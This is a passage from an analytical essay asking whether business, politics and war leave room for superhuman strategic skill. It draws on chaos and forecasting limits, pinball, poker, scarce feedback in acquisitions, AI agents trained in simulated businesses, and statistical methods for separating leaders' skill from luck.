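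The comparison with small children also leads to a prediction that doesn't rely on hindsight. If business leaders and generals really play like small children, a moderate advantage in money or troops should have little effect on who wins, because in chess an extra piece matters much less between weak players. Kaufman, quoted by titotal, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 Elo points when the weaker player is around the strength of an international master, but perhaps 50 among average eight-year-olds, who soon give pieces away anyway. At 174 points to a level, the knight is worth nearly six levels near master strength and less than a third of a level among the children.

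## Why might business, politics and war be shallow?

A longer contest, a larger world and the freedom to change the rules help the better strategist only if they can tell which moves will work. People who think business, politics and war are shallow mostly doubt this. They argue that the future is too chaotic to plan for, that people already make many decisions about as well as anyone could, or that rivals soon cancel any advantage.

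### Chaos and long-range plans

In late 2022, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that intelligence helps less the further ahead a plan reaches. They compare strategy to weather forecasting. A detailed simulation of the atmosphere easily beats a simple rule at predicting tomorrow's weather, but its lead shrinks with each extra day until it does no better than the average for the time of year, which anyone can look up. They expect the same in companies and countries, where many people react to one another and each is hard to predict.

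In a chaotic system, tiny errors grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster's initial error is ε, it doubles every τ months, and the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches Δ. The forecast then lasts for

T = τ × log₂(Δ/ε) months.

Forecast length grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, so large gains in precision lengthen a forecast only a little. If errors double every month, measuring the present a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by about ten months. Another ten months would take another thousandfold improvement.

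Barak and Edelman don't say that economies or governments meet the mathematical definition of chaos, and nobody knows the doubling time for errors in predicting an election or a war. Error-growth times vary enormously between physical systems. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, gives a typical time of less than a second for chaotic networks of neurons and probably more than 100,000 years for the slow flow of rock inside the Earth. Presumably a plan that depends on a rival's mood becomes outdated much sooner than one that depends on how many steel mills the rival has.

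In a contest, forecasting slightly further ahead than an opponent can also be a big advantage. A general who can forecast storms six days ahead may be able to choose the day of the battle if the enemy can forecast only five.

### The engineer and the chief executive

Barak and Edelman conclude that an AI engineer will be much more useful than an AI chief executive. People can test a bridge design or a piece of software before anyone depends on it, but nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

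Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. The human can use any advice the advisers can explain in terms of something measurable, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The all-AI firm would have a large advantage only if it could find winning strategies that nobody can explain this way. A chess engine uses such a strategy when it sacrifices its queen and only a vast tree of moves and replies justifies the sacrifice. Barak and Edelman think such trees are of little use in a world full of surprises. They also note that Swedish chief executives score lower on cognitive tests than Swedish doctors.

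AI Impacts accepts that extra intelligence helps less in a chaotic setting, but does not accept that leadership therefore takes less skill. A leader still has to find good rules of thumb and know when to use them. On this view, Barak and Edelman have given a reason to expect a smaller gap between a superintelligent AI and people with AI advisers, but not a gap close to zero. This seems logically right to me, since the benefit of extra intelligence can shrink without disappearing.

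A reader of the essay objected that human executives can absorb very little information. Jeff Bezos could perhaps read a thousand pages a day about Amazon. An AI could take in millions of times as much, down to the records of individual customers' visits, and might find patterns that any summary would leave out. Barak and Edelman would give that work to AI advisers. But if the advisers do nearly all the analysis and the executive approves whatever they recommend, it will make little difference to the firm's rivals which of them is officially in charge.

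Neither author seems to have withdrawn the argument, though Edelman conceded at the time that good evidence on how intelligence affects long-term planning was very hard to find. Barak now works on AI alignment at OpenAI. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), on his blog Windows on Theory, describes exponential growth in AI capabilities but doesn't return to the question of long-term strategy. He also recently advised safety researchers to aim for measurable results within a few years, because the future beyond that is "extremely uncertain".

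His expectations for AI may still have grown. He appears to have written a comment under his 2025 post *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* predicting that AI systems will progress from tasks that take minutes to tasks that take months, then manage teams of other AIs, and perhaps serve as mayor of a town. That is compatible with the 2022 essay, which allowed that AI might do a leader's job and denied only that it would have a large advantage there. Long software projects don't test the essay's claim either, because a programmer can run the code every few minutes and correct mistakes.

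### Pinball

The clearest example of a limit on prediction is in Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (2023), which describes a ball bouncing without friction among three round disks, each 2 cm in radius and 5 cm from the others. If two balls on parallel paths hit a disk at slightly different points, its curved edge sends them off at slightly different angles. The gap between them is at least 2 × 5/2 = 5 times as wide by the time they reach the next disk.

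After 12 bounces, the gap has grown by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million. An initial error the width of an atom has become 2.4 cm, which is enough to decide whether the ball hits the next disk. Quantum mechanics rules out a much more precise launch, so no intelligence can predict the path beyond about 12 bounces.

Yet some people are far better at pinball than others, and the limit on predicting the ball puts hardly any limit on the best players' scores. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to the flippers, which mostly keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, one commenter quoted Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, until they are exhausted.

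A commenter in the same discussion argues that quick reactions, good predictions and strong interventions can substitute for one another. The plasma in a fusion reactor is so chaotic that it would escape within milliseconds if a fast control system didn't keep correcting it. In terms of the formula, each correction shrinks the error before it reaches Δ, so the controller never needs a long forecast. Some systems can be controlled without a forecast. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, which normally swings chaotically but can stay upright when vibrated rapidly.

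*How Predictive Minds Explain and Control Dynamical Systems* (Tikhonov et al.) found something similar in small neural networks that interacted with simple systems. In many cases the networks were better at controlling a system than at predicting it. Similarly, a government that can't forecast next year's hurricanes can still stop subsidizing houses on the coast. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another essay about chaos, argued more generally that a capable planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

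Unlike a pinball machine, an opponent can deliberately make control harder. In a war, the side that expects to lose an orderly contest has good reason to make it disorderly, and it can attack the radios and supply lines its enemy needs to make quick corrections. Some decisions are also hard to correct. A central bank can adjust interest rates every few weeks, but a government can't take back an invasion. Control is therefore a strong reply for the daily running of a company or an army, but a weaker one for the few large gambles that sometimes decide its fate.

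### Low ceilings

Tasks other than prediction can have a ceiling too. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that a task can leave little room for improvement because people already do it almost perfectly, or because it is too hard for anyone to do well. Grace gives examples of both. People can already solve a Rubik's cube about as reliably as any machine could. At the other extreme, AI probably can't forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, and some mathematical problems have proven limits on how well any computer can perform. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor claim that people are also close to the limit at forecasting political events.

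Products such as Grace's forks fall in between, and already provide most of the value they ever could. If most of a company's work is like making forks, a brilliant manager can add little.

That conclusion depends on how the parts of the business fit together. Suppose a company has 20 departments, each performing at 95% of the ideal. If their contributions add up, the company is also at 95%, and perfect management would improve it by about 5%. If the losses compound, as when each stage of a factory spoils 5% of what it receives, the company reaches only 0.95²⁰, or 36%, of the ideal. Perfect management would then nearly triple its output, even though each department could improve only slightly.

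Politics depends heavily on persuasion, and Barak and Edelman suspect that persuasion has a low ceiling too. They compare it to getting a dog to give up a bone, where being much smarter than the dog is of limited help. AI Impacts adds that if brain activity is chaotic, even a perfect copy of someone's brain would soon stop behaving like the original, so an AI could not find the ideal argument by testing arguments on a simulated voter.

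People do get bones away from dogs, though, usually by offering something better. They also train dogs over months, which no dog does to another. Neither method requires predicting exactly what the dog will do. Likewise, a politician doesn't need a script that works on one particular voter, because winning over a slightly larger share of millions of voters is enough.

Some political disputes may have no solution. *Playing in the dark*, a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of the Vatican and the Chinese Communist Party, which both claim the right to appoint Catholic bishops in China. Its author can't imagine how even a superintelligence would resolve that dispute. But each side can still bargain well or badly, and can improve its position without settling who has the right to appoint bishops, so the lack of a solution that satisfies everyone doesn't limit strategic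 skill.

### When the best choice barely matters

Simple calculus suggests that many decisions are as forgiving as setting a shop's prices. When the payoff varies smoothly with the choice, it barely changes near the best option. The loss from a small mistake grows with the square of the mistake's size, so halving the mistake cuts the loss to a quarter.

Suppose a shop pays $10 for each lamp and sells 30 − p lamps a day at a price of p dollars. The best price is $20, which gives a profit of $100 a day.

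| Price | Lamps sold | Daily profit | Loss compared with the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | 10 | $100 | 0% |
| $21.00 | 9 | $99 | 1% |
| $22.00 | 8 | $96 | 4% |
| $25.00 | 5 | $75 | 25% |

A manager who charges $21 is already within 1% of the best possible result, so the owner might never notice if a perfect reasoner took over the pricing. Lowering the price from $25 to $21 is worth 24 times as much as lowering it from $21 to $20, and it takes only ordinary competence. If most decisions are like this, becoming competent improves results a lot, but further skill adds very little.

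The calculation assumes that the shop should be selling lamps. Smoothness means that fine adjustments near the top of a hill gain almost nothing, but there may still be a much higher hill somewhere else. A company can price its film cameras perfectly and still go bankrupt because its customers have switched to phones. Finding the higher hill may take great skill, or just the luck of starting nearby. Smoothness is therefore a good reason to think that routine management is shallow, but a poor reason to think the same of choices between very different strategies.

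The argument also fails where the outcome depends on a sharp threshold. A company that bids one dollar too little for a contract loses the whole contract, and a candidate can lose an election by one vote.

### Poker and history

*Playing in the dark* argues that shaping history is like playing poker, where expertise adds little and luck matters a lot. Players who have learned to fold weak hands and bet strong ones already have most of the advantage that skill can give. According to the essay, a strong professional's edge over a merely competent player is about 5% of the money wagered, and luck outweighs skill over fewer than roughly 100,000 hands.

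The essay's figure of 100,000 hands is plausible for players who are fairly close in ability. *Beyond Chance?*, the study of online poker, found that 1,500 hands were enough for a player from the top 1% to finish ahead of one from the bottom 1% three times out of four, but those players were much further apart in skill. The number of hands needed is inversely proportional to the square of the skill gap, so players one eighth as far apart would need 64 times as many hands, or 96,000.

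It is a little pessimistic about professionals, however. Ordinary results for a good player in online no-limit hold'em are an average win of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). Such a player has about a 69% chance of being ahead after 10,000 hands and a 94% chance after 100,000. The 5% figure is harder to check because players usually count their winnings per hundred hands instead of per dollar bet.

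If we take the 5% at face value and treat a hand as one even-money bet, the professional wins 52.5% of the time, an advantage of only a tenth of a level. Poker players make up for this by playing many hands. The essay argues that humanity can't do the same with powerful AI, because it will arrive only once.

But a one-off event can still involve thousands of decisions, so it need not count as a single hand. The comparison is also weak evidence of how much better players could get. Strong professionals may be only slightly better than competent amateurs because neither can see their opponents' cards. Someone who could work out those cards from the way people bet would have an edge far above 5%.

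The essay's historical example is the Vietnam War. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, brought in young analysts known as the Whiz Kids. The essay describes their deliberations as careful and conflicted, yet the war ended in catastrophe for the United States. This is a good reason not to assume that clever people win wars. But the United States lost to opponents with far fewer resources, so someone who believes in strategic skill could also cite the war as evidence for it.

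### Rivals who catch up

Even a real advantage may not last. When traders notice a pattern in share prices, they buy or sell to profit from it, and their trades erase the pattern. Competitors copy a successful product, and armies develop defenses against a new weapon. Grace imagines that with better AI, companies might go through a few rounds of new strategies and countermoves, after which they would all recognize the tricks and the contest would settle down again.

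The usual reply is that a faster innovator can stay ahead. Suppose a company makes a useful improvement every six months and its rivals need a year to copy each one. The company will always be two improvements ahead. In general,

average lead = improvements per year × years needed to copy one.

If the rivals learn to copy within three months, the average lead falls to half an improvement. The company then has an advantage only half the time.

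By this formula, faster thinking doesn't necessarily produce a larger lead. If AI makes both invention and copying ten times as fast, the lead stays the same. It grows only if one side speeds up more than the other, or if its methods are hard to copy even for someone who has seen the results. The formula also assumes a steady supply of improvements. Grace suggests AI might bring a brief golden age of science, after which the easy discoveries would run out again.

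A temporary lead can be enough if it secures something lasting. An army that is ahead for one summer may capture a city it can hold for decades, and a company may sign up customers who find it too much trouble to leave. Defenses can last too. Barak and Edelman hope that people with AI tools could produce much more software that is mathematically proven to meet its security requirements. If a proof rules out an attack, a faster version of the same attack will also fail, though the proof covers only the requirements someone thought to specify. In a contest like that, innovating faster helps only while unprotected targets remain.

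### Impossible or just expensive

People who argue that strategic competition is shallow often confuse the claim that no one can do better with the claim that doing better costs too much. In pinball, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimeter can predict about three bounces. Better cameras and machinery could extend that toward 12, but cost is the obstacle because each additional bounce requires five times the precision. Beyond about 12 bounces, physics prevents prediction.

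The boundary is much harder to find in business, politics and war, because what looks like chance to one person may be predictable to someone who knows more. A commenter in the pinball discussion gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to the people watching but not to a robot with a high-speed camera. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that we have no good reason to think people have already found most of the predictable patterns in the world. It adds that a careless version of the chaos argument would prove that people can't plan either.

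When the obstacle is computation, cheaper computers will gradually remove it. No executive has time to read every customer's records, but an AI might. Missing information is a different problem. Another commenter pointed out that an AI that had read every study of a food's effect on a disease still couldn't resolve the uncertainty in those studies until someone took better measurements. Likewise, a company may have to launch a product to learn whether people want it, and a general can't calculate what an enemy will do before the enemy has decided.

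## What does scarce feedback do to skill?

Launching products is a slow way to learn what people want, because a company can launch only a limited number of them. A chess player can finish 20 fast games in a day, then check every move with an engine. A chief executive may make a few major decisions a year, wait years for the results, and never learn what the alternatives would have brought. Many generals never command in a major war, and few command in more than one.

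### Four hundred decisions

Suppose each major decision either succeeds or fails, and someone without skill succeeds half the time. Over n independent decisions, luck gives that person's success rate a standard error of 0.5/√n. Two standard errors is the usual threshold for ruling out luck. For someone whose true success rate is p, the expected record reaches it after

n = 1/(p − 0.5)² decisions.

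| True success rate | Decisions needed | Years at four decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 1,600 | 400 |
| 55% | 400 | 100 |
| 60% | 100 | 25 |
| 73% | 19 | 5 |

It therefore takes a century to distinguish a decision-maker who is right 55% of the time from one who is right half the time. Even then, about half of all 55% decision-makers would miss the threshold through bad luck. They would need about 800 decisions to have an 80% chance of passing.

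Learning which of two methods works better takes even longer, because a chief executive has to compare two uncertain success rates. If one method succeeds 55% of the time and the other 50%, it takes about 800 trials of each to tell which is better, which would take the chief executive 400 years and the chess player 80 days.

Large differences show up much sooner. A leader who was right 73% of the time, a full level above chance, would stand out within five years. Leaders also learn from early signs, such as sales figures, long before they know a product's lifetime profit. But these signs can mislead, since a very low price can attract many customers to a shop and still put it out of business.

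### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman studied errors in judgment, while Gary Klein studied experts who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about when to trust an expert's intuition, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs an expert can notice that have a stable link to what happens next. The expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition holds.

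Nurses in intensive care units for newborns meet both conditions, and some can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests do. Kahneman and Klein think there are almost no valid cues for predicting the future prices of individual shares or long-term political events. But they put warfare in the same class as poker, where luck matters but the best moves reliably improve the chances of success. If they are right, there is a lot of skill to learn in war, but a general who fights only one war has little chance to learn it.

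They also think that most professionals are skilled at only some parts of their jobs. An intelligence analyst may get plenty of feedback on short-term judgments but only late, sparse and ambiguous feedback on long-term ones, yet feel equally confident about both. A chief executive could be an expert negotiator but a novice at choosing which industry to enter.

The psychologist Robin Hogarth called an environment "wicked" if its feedback teaches the wrong lesson. His best example is an early 20th-century doctor who often correctly predicted which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease. The opposite is a kind environment, where the situations people learn from closely match those in which they later use what they learned, according to a definition the engineer Marc Brooker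 (2019) quotes in *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*.

Feedback can mislead in business, as it did in the typhoid ward. A grocer who orders too few strawberries sells out by noon. The till records only the strawberries sold, so the grocer concludes that demand is low and orders too few again, and four hundred more days of this would only strengthen that belief.

### Learning from one case

Organizations still have to learn from rare events. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways of doing so. An organization can study the event in more detail and from more points of view, or it can simulate experience it never had. For example, an air force might reconstruct one lost battle minute by minute, or treat a near-collision as if the planes had hit each other.

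However, studying one event in detail is a poor substitute for observing many. If investigators find 20 unusual things about a lost battle, any of them could be the cause, and they can't tell which from one defeat. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* therefore offers no guarantee that these methods produce valid knowledge or better performance.

Company takeovers are a good test of whether organizations learn despite scarce feedback, because some firms make many of them. Langosch and Tumlinson, in *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, combined 89 studies covering 83,132 acquisitions. The correlation between a buyer's experience and a deal's success was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.05. Experience therefore accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in results.

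The correlation varied with the measure of success. It was 0.01, indistinguishable from zero, for share prices, 0.03 for financial ratios such as return on assets, and 0.13 for managers' ratings of their own deals. Langosch and Tumlinson suggest that insiders can see benefits that outsiders miss, but experienced buyers may also overrate their own deals. The share-price result is weak evidence against learning, since another good deal will not surprise investors who already expect an experienced buyer to choose well.

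Some kinds of experience seem to help more than others. *When do firms learn from their acquisition experience?* (Hayward, 2002) examined 214 acquisitions and found that earlier deals helped if they were moderately similar to the new one and had led to small losses. A newer study, described by the University of California, Riverside (2025), found better stock-market results at companies that left longer gaps between acquisitions, which may have given them time to learn from each one.

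Experience can also mislead. Langosch and Tumlinson retell the story of the tobacco company Philip Morris, which successfully absorbed Miller Brewing and then bought 7-Up, thinking soft drinks were reasonably similar to beer. It used the same methods at 7-Up, lost $25 million and sold the business.

### Unreached skill and absent skill

A correlation of 0.03, like a narrow spread of skill, has two possible explanations. Buying companies may take little more than ordinary competence, or it may reward great skill that no firm has made enough deals to develop.

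If people could play only one game of chess a year and learned nothing from it except who won, the most experienced players would still be terrible after 40 years and 40 games. Records would show almost no benefit from experience. The skill chain would be just as long as it is now, because the rules would be the same, but nearly all of it would be above the best living player.

Scarce feedback is therefore a reason to think that present leaders sit low on the skill chain, but it isn't evidence of how long the chain is. It weakens one argument for shallowness, that so many clever and motivated people would have found any better strategies by now, but it doesn't show that better strategies exist.

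A simple formula can sometimes show that experts have room to improve. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' predictions with those of statistical formulas. The formulas did better in 63 studies and worse in only 8. In another study, a researcher built a statistical model of how each of 29 clinicians made diagnoses. The models nearly always outperformed the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the clinicians' rules more consistently. This kind of improvement requires no new feedback, but it may not be large, since the formulas were often wrong too.

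Kahneman and Klein are less convincing when they infer from experts' failure at long-term political forecasting that the task is impossible. A forecaster who waits ten years for each answer can hardly learn, so experts might do no better than newspaper readers even if skill were possible. Their stronger argument is that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, and nobody could have predicted how.

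### The same shortage for an AI

If scarce feedback has left room for greater skill, an AI would still have to learn from the same few results, unless it had another way to learn. In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train AI agents, a model attempts a task and the training strengthens whatever led to a good score. If the score is only pass or fail, each attempt yields at most one bit of information. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that early reasoning models learned less than one bit per 10,000 tokens (roughly word fragments) of their longest reasoning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* replies that the data are limited and that training has probably become much more efficient since.

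Long tasks make feedback scarcer. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete a ten-step task 35% of the time, but a 100-step task only about once in 38,000 attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans et al., 2026) describes a simulated task that took more than 12 million attempts to produce one success. Its method largely solves the problem by rewarding partial progress, but this requires a worked solution to measure progress against, and nobody has one for the next war. Long tasks are less of a problem in business, because a company can get many steps wrong and still make some profit.

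### Practice in simulation

Simulation makes practice fast and cheap, and it lets a learner rewind and try a different decision. Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026), in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, built a simulated produce wholesaler in which an AI buys stock for 90 days. The simulation includes the strawberry problem, because empty shelves hide lost sales. Restaurants that receive short deliveries also order less in the following weeks. Only 3 of 16 leading models made more money than a fixed buying rule.

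The researchers then restored the simulator to mornings from earlier runs and had a smaller open model, Qwen3.8-27B, continue four times from each. They rewarded the continuations that ended with more profit than the original run. After 64 of these, they tested the model on a business it had never seen. The trained model abandoned its policy of protecting customers from shortages about once a quarter, compared with six times a quarter for the untrained model. It lost more than $10,000 in one of the 12 test quarters, while the untrained model did so in three.

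Average profit rose by $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the gain could be luck. If the difference held up, it would reach two standard errors after about 28 test quarters for each version of the model. A real wholesaler, which can use only one version at a time, would need 14 years to run both sets of quarters, while a simulator can run them all at once.

An agent trained in simulation learns the designers' assumptions, which may be wrong. In the simulated wholesaler, restaurants react to short deliveries according to a fixed rule, but real restaurants may be more or less patient. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents can learn tricks that fail outside the simulator. According to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), simulators are least realistic when they simulate people, and they also become unreliable in situations they were not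 built for. Original strategies are especially likely to lead to such situations. Simulation should therefore help more with supply lines and stock levels than with predicting how a rival government will respond.

### Records and copies

An AI could also learn from other people's experience. The 83,132 acquisitions in the combined studies would be enough to distinguish a 50.4% success rate from a 50% one, if the records were independent and comparable. Kahneman and Klein say that formulas need many similar cases, a reliable measure of success and conditions that are unlikely to change. Wars mostly don't meet these requirements, though personal loans meet them well enough that formulas have largely replaced loan officers.

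Records also omit what would have happened if someone had decided differently. *MiniCorp* (2026) gives this as a reason for building a simulated company, and adds that real company records are scarce, expensive and often private. Bansal and colleagues trained a model to copy 65,235 recorded actions from profitable runs of their wholesaler. In 24 tests, the model broke down 17 times and never beat the original run. The breakdowns came from malformed commands and overlong outputs, and the records left out the reasoning behind the actions, so this is mainly evidence against copying actions blindly.

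Many copies of an AI could collect new results instead. A hundred copies running a hundred companies, with four major decisions a year each, would produce 400 results in one year. If those results had an average correlation of 0.08, for example because of recessions, they would be as informative as only about 12 independent ones. The copies can avoid much of this loss by running an experiment in which half of them use one method and half use another during the same recession, so that its effect largely cancels out of the comparison.

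But copies don't shorten the wait for each result. A strategy that takes ten years to work takes ten years in every company, and a hundred copies can't fight the same war a hundred times.

### Transfer from other tasks

The remaining possibility is that an AI learns general skills where feedback is plentiful and uses them where it is scarce. In *h1*, Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) joined sixth-grade math problems into longer chains and trained models on them. The models' accuracy on harder benchmarks, some at competition level, rose by a factor of up to 2.06. This is good evidence that the ability to reason through many steps can carry over to harder problems, but it comes only from mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

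Written advice can also transfer knowledge. When Bansal and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B tips from wholesalers and formulas for estimating hidden demand, profit rose by $959 (standard error $332). But models don't always use the right information when they have it. In 323 simulated quarters in which short deliveries drove customers away, leading models wrote down the connection in 69 and protected all their customers within three days in only 12.

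The trained model also had trouble applying what it knew to a new business, much as Philip Morris did. In the business the researchers used to develop its instructions, it cut an increasingly unreliable supplier's share of orders from 64% to 47%. In the unfamiliar business, where the reliable alternatives took two days to deliver instead of one, it raised the unreliable supplier's share from 67% to 75%, even though it had recorded in its notes that the supplier was canceling 15–20% of orders.

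## How can depth be estimated where matches are not repeated?

Researchers, like executives and generals, have little feedback to learn from. They can't fit a win–loss model like Jerdee and Newman's to an industry or a war without a long record of who beat whom. But they can estimate parts of the skill chain in other ways. Variance decomposition, tests of persistence and natural experiments all compare people with one another, so they can measure only the spread of skill among current competitors. Handicap trials, scaling curves and ceiling estimates can also estimate the headroom above those competitors.

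### Subtracting luck

Even equally skilled competitors get different results. If each has an even chance in every one of n contests, luck alone gives their win rates a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, which is 5 percentage points over 100 contests. Suppose the observed standard deviation is 8 points. If luck and skill are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, so skill accounts for

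8² − 5² = 39

of the total variance of 64, or 61%. The standard deviation of skill is √39, or about 6.2 points.

*Quantifying luck vs. skill in sports* (2014), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, quotes the same calculation for baseball, by the analysts Phil Birnbaum and Tom Tango. Teams' win rates over a 162-game season have a standard deviation of 7.0 percentage points. Luck alone would produce 3.9, which leaves 5.8 for talent.

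Skill's share of the variance depends on how many contests each competitor plays. In the table, the spread of skill stays at 6.2 points and only the number of contests changes.

| Contests per competitor | Spread from luck (points) | Observed spread (points) | Skill's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 | 17.0 | 13% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 6.4 | 94% |

This is why American football can look lucky by one measure and like the least lucky of the big American sports by another. In his book *The Success Equation* (2012), the investment strategist Michael Mauboussin applied variance decomposition to season results and found a lot of luck in football, where each team played only 16 games. Gilbert and Wells instead estimated the luck in a single match, and found less in football than in basketball, hockey or baseball. They also point out that Mauboussin's method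 counts an easy schedule as skill, because it uses raw win rates without adjusting for the strength of each team's opponents.

A share of 61% can also come from small differences between competitors. In the worked example, a competitor one standard deviation above average beats an average opponent 56% of the time, an advantage of about a quarter of a level.

Chief executives don't play a fixed number of contests at even odds, so no simple formula gives the amount of luck to subtract. Studies of the "CEO effect" use a regression instead. It first attributes differences in profit to the year, the industry and the company, then attributes to chief executives whatever changes when one replaces another. The management researcher Markus Fitza tested this procedure in 2014 by replacing real profits with random numbers. The regression still attributed 13.3% of the variation to chief executives, compared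 with 17.7% in the real data, according to *Reaffirming the CEO effect is significant and much larger than chance* (Quigley and Graffin, 2017). Over a few years, almost any executive's average will be above or below the company's by chance, and the regression attributes that difference to the executive.

Quigley and Graffin replied that, with a different statistical model, the estimated CEO effect is almost zero in random numbers (0.1%) but still large in real profits. Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, answered that better statistics don't solve the problem under more realistic assumptions about chance. He has a point, because the random numbers in these tests were independent from year to year, while real luck often comes in runs. An oil company's chief executive who happens to serve during a five-year boom will look highly skilled in any model that treats each year's luck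 as independent.

Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, account for runs of luck by shuffling the leaders. They calculate how much of the variation in results the real sequence of leaders explains. Then they randomly reorder each organization's leaders, keeping the length of each tenure, and repeat the calculation many times. Booms and slumps should add as much to the variation explained by the shuffled sequences as by the real one, so if the real one explains more, leaders probably matter.

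Suppose a company earns $10 million, $10 million and $4 million in three years, with one chief executive for the first two and another for the third. The real order of the executives explains all of the variation in earnings. If the second executive had served first, that order would explain only 25%. The real order would explain more half the time by chance, so one company proves nothing, but a consistent pattern across hundreds of companies could. The method can't be used for two leaders who served equally long, because swapping them divides the years in the same way. Using it also means assuming how soon a leader's decisions affect results, which is difficult for ten-year strategies.

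Another approach is to compare a contest with one whose share of luck we know. Duersch, Lambrecht and Oechssler compared poker with a version of chess in which coin tosses decided some of the games. According to Heidelberg University's *Skat and Poker* (2020), replacing every other chess game with a coin toss cut the standard deviation of the ratings from over 170 points to 45. The standard deviations for poker and the German card game skat did not exceed 30. Replacing half the games cut the spread by almost three quarters, so the spread can't be read as a percentage of skill. The comparison also assumes that skill varies as much among poker players as among chess players.

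### Do winners keep winning?

If skill lasts, people who did well in one period should tend to do well in the next. In the worked example, skill makes up 61% of the variance, so if nobody's skill changes, the correlation between two periods of 100 contests will be 0.61. Results will also show regression to the mean. Someone who wins 60 contests in the first period will on average win about 56 in the second, because 39% of the lead was luck.

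Tango's shortcut for estimating a baseball team's true win rate is to add 74 average games, 37 wins and 37 losses, to its record. A team that has won 100 games and lost 62 then counts as 137–99, so its estimated true win rate is 58% instead of 62%. Birnbaum found through algebra that the same 74 games work for a team that has played only eight. The number is 0.25/t², where t is the standard deviation of talent, so it doesn't depend on how many games the team has played.

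Getty, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Luck and the Law*, used persistence to study fantasy sports, in which people assemble imaginary teams and score points from real athletes' performances. They compared each player's win rates in the first and second halves of a season. In a game of pure luck, every player's win rates would approach 50% as the number of games grew. In a game of skill, win rates would differ between players, but each player's would be about the same in both halves.

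Getty and colleagues found persistent skill, but first had to correct for players who gave up. People tended to quit after a run of losses, so the final games of those who had played only a few times looked unusually bad. To correct for this, they dropped each player's last five games. The gambling company FanDuel supplied the data and part of the funding. It had an interest in showing that its games required skill, but had no editorial control. Companies and generals also drop out after defeats, and often leave no records of their own.

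Persistent success is harder to interpret outside games, because inherited resources can look like skill. A company with a famous brand, a valuable patent and a large bank balance may beat its rivals every year under mediocre managers. In sports, researchers can correct for some advantages of position. Because NBA teams play both at home and away, Aoki and colleagues could estimate that playing at home adds nine percentage points to an underdog's chance of winning. Companies don't swap resources with their rivals, so this method can't separate the effect of those resources from that of skill.

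Early success can also create later success by itself. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes forecasts made before a film's release from forecasts made after its opening weekend. The later forecasts are much better, but partly because popular things attract attention and become more popular. A studio can learn little from these forecasts about how to make a successful film. A correlation between a company's profits one year and the next has the same weakness.

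Persistence can also understate skill. If rivals copy a strategy within a year, the advantage disappears and the records show no persistence, even if inventing the strategy took great skill.

### Changing the player but not the position

Researchers use natural experiments to try to separate the effects of leaders from the effects of what they inherited. In the best-known example, which Berry and Fowler describe, the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken studied national leaders who died unexpectedly in office. After such a death, the country keeps its army, factories and neighbors but gets a new leader at a moment nobody chose. Jones and Olken compared economic growth in the old leader's last two years with growth in the successor's first two, and tested whether growth changed more than chance would explain.

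The unexpected timing matters because boards and voters tend to remove leaders after bad years, and a year that was bad because of luck will usually be followed by a better one, whoever is in charge. Berry and Fowler's simulations suggest that this bias is small in the cases they studied.

But deaths are rare, and growth is noisy. Suppose chance makes a country's growth vary by 4 percentage points from year to year, and leaders differ by 2 points. About 30 deaths would then be enough to expect a clear result, by the usual formula for comparing variances. If leaders differ by only half a point, which would still add up over a decade, it would take about 8,000 deaths. So a study that finds no effect rules out only large differences between leaders. Two years may also be too short for a strategy to show results, and a death can disrupt a government regardless of who takes over.

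Leaders who move between posts provide more cases. Yao and Zhang, whose study Berry and Fowler also discuss, studied Chinese mayors, some of whom serve in several cities. If growth improves wherever a particular mayor goes, the cities are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the government chooses where to send its mayors, and if it sends its favorites to cities that are about to boom, those mayors will look more skilled than they are. Assigning leaders at random would solve this, but few organizations do so.

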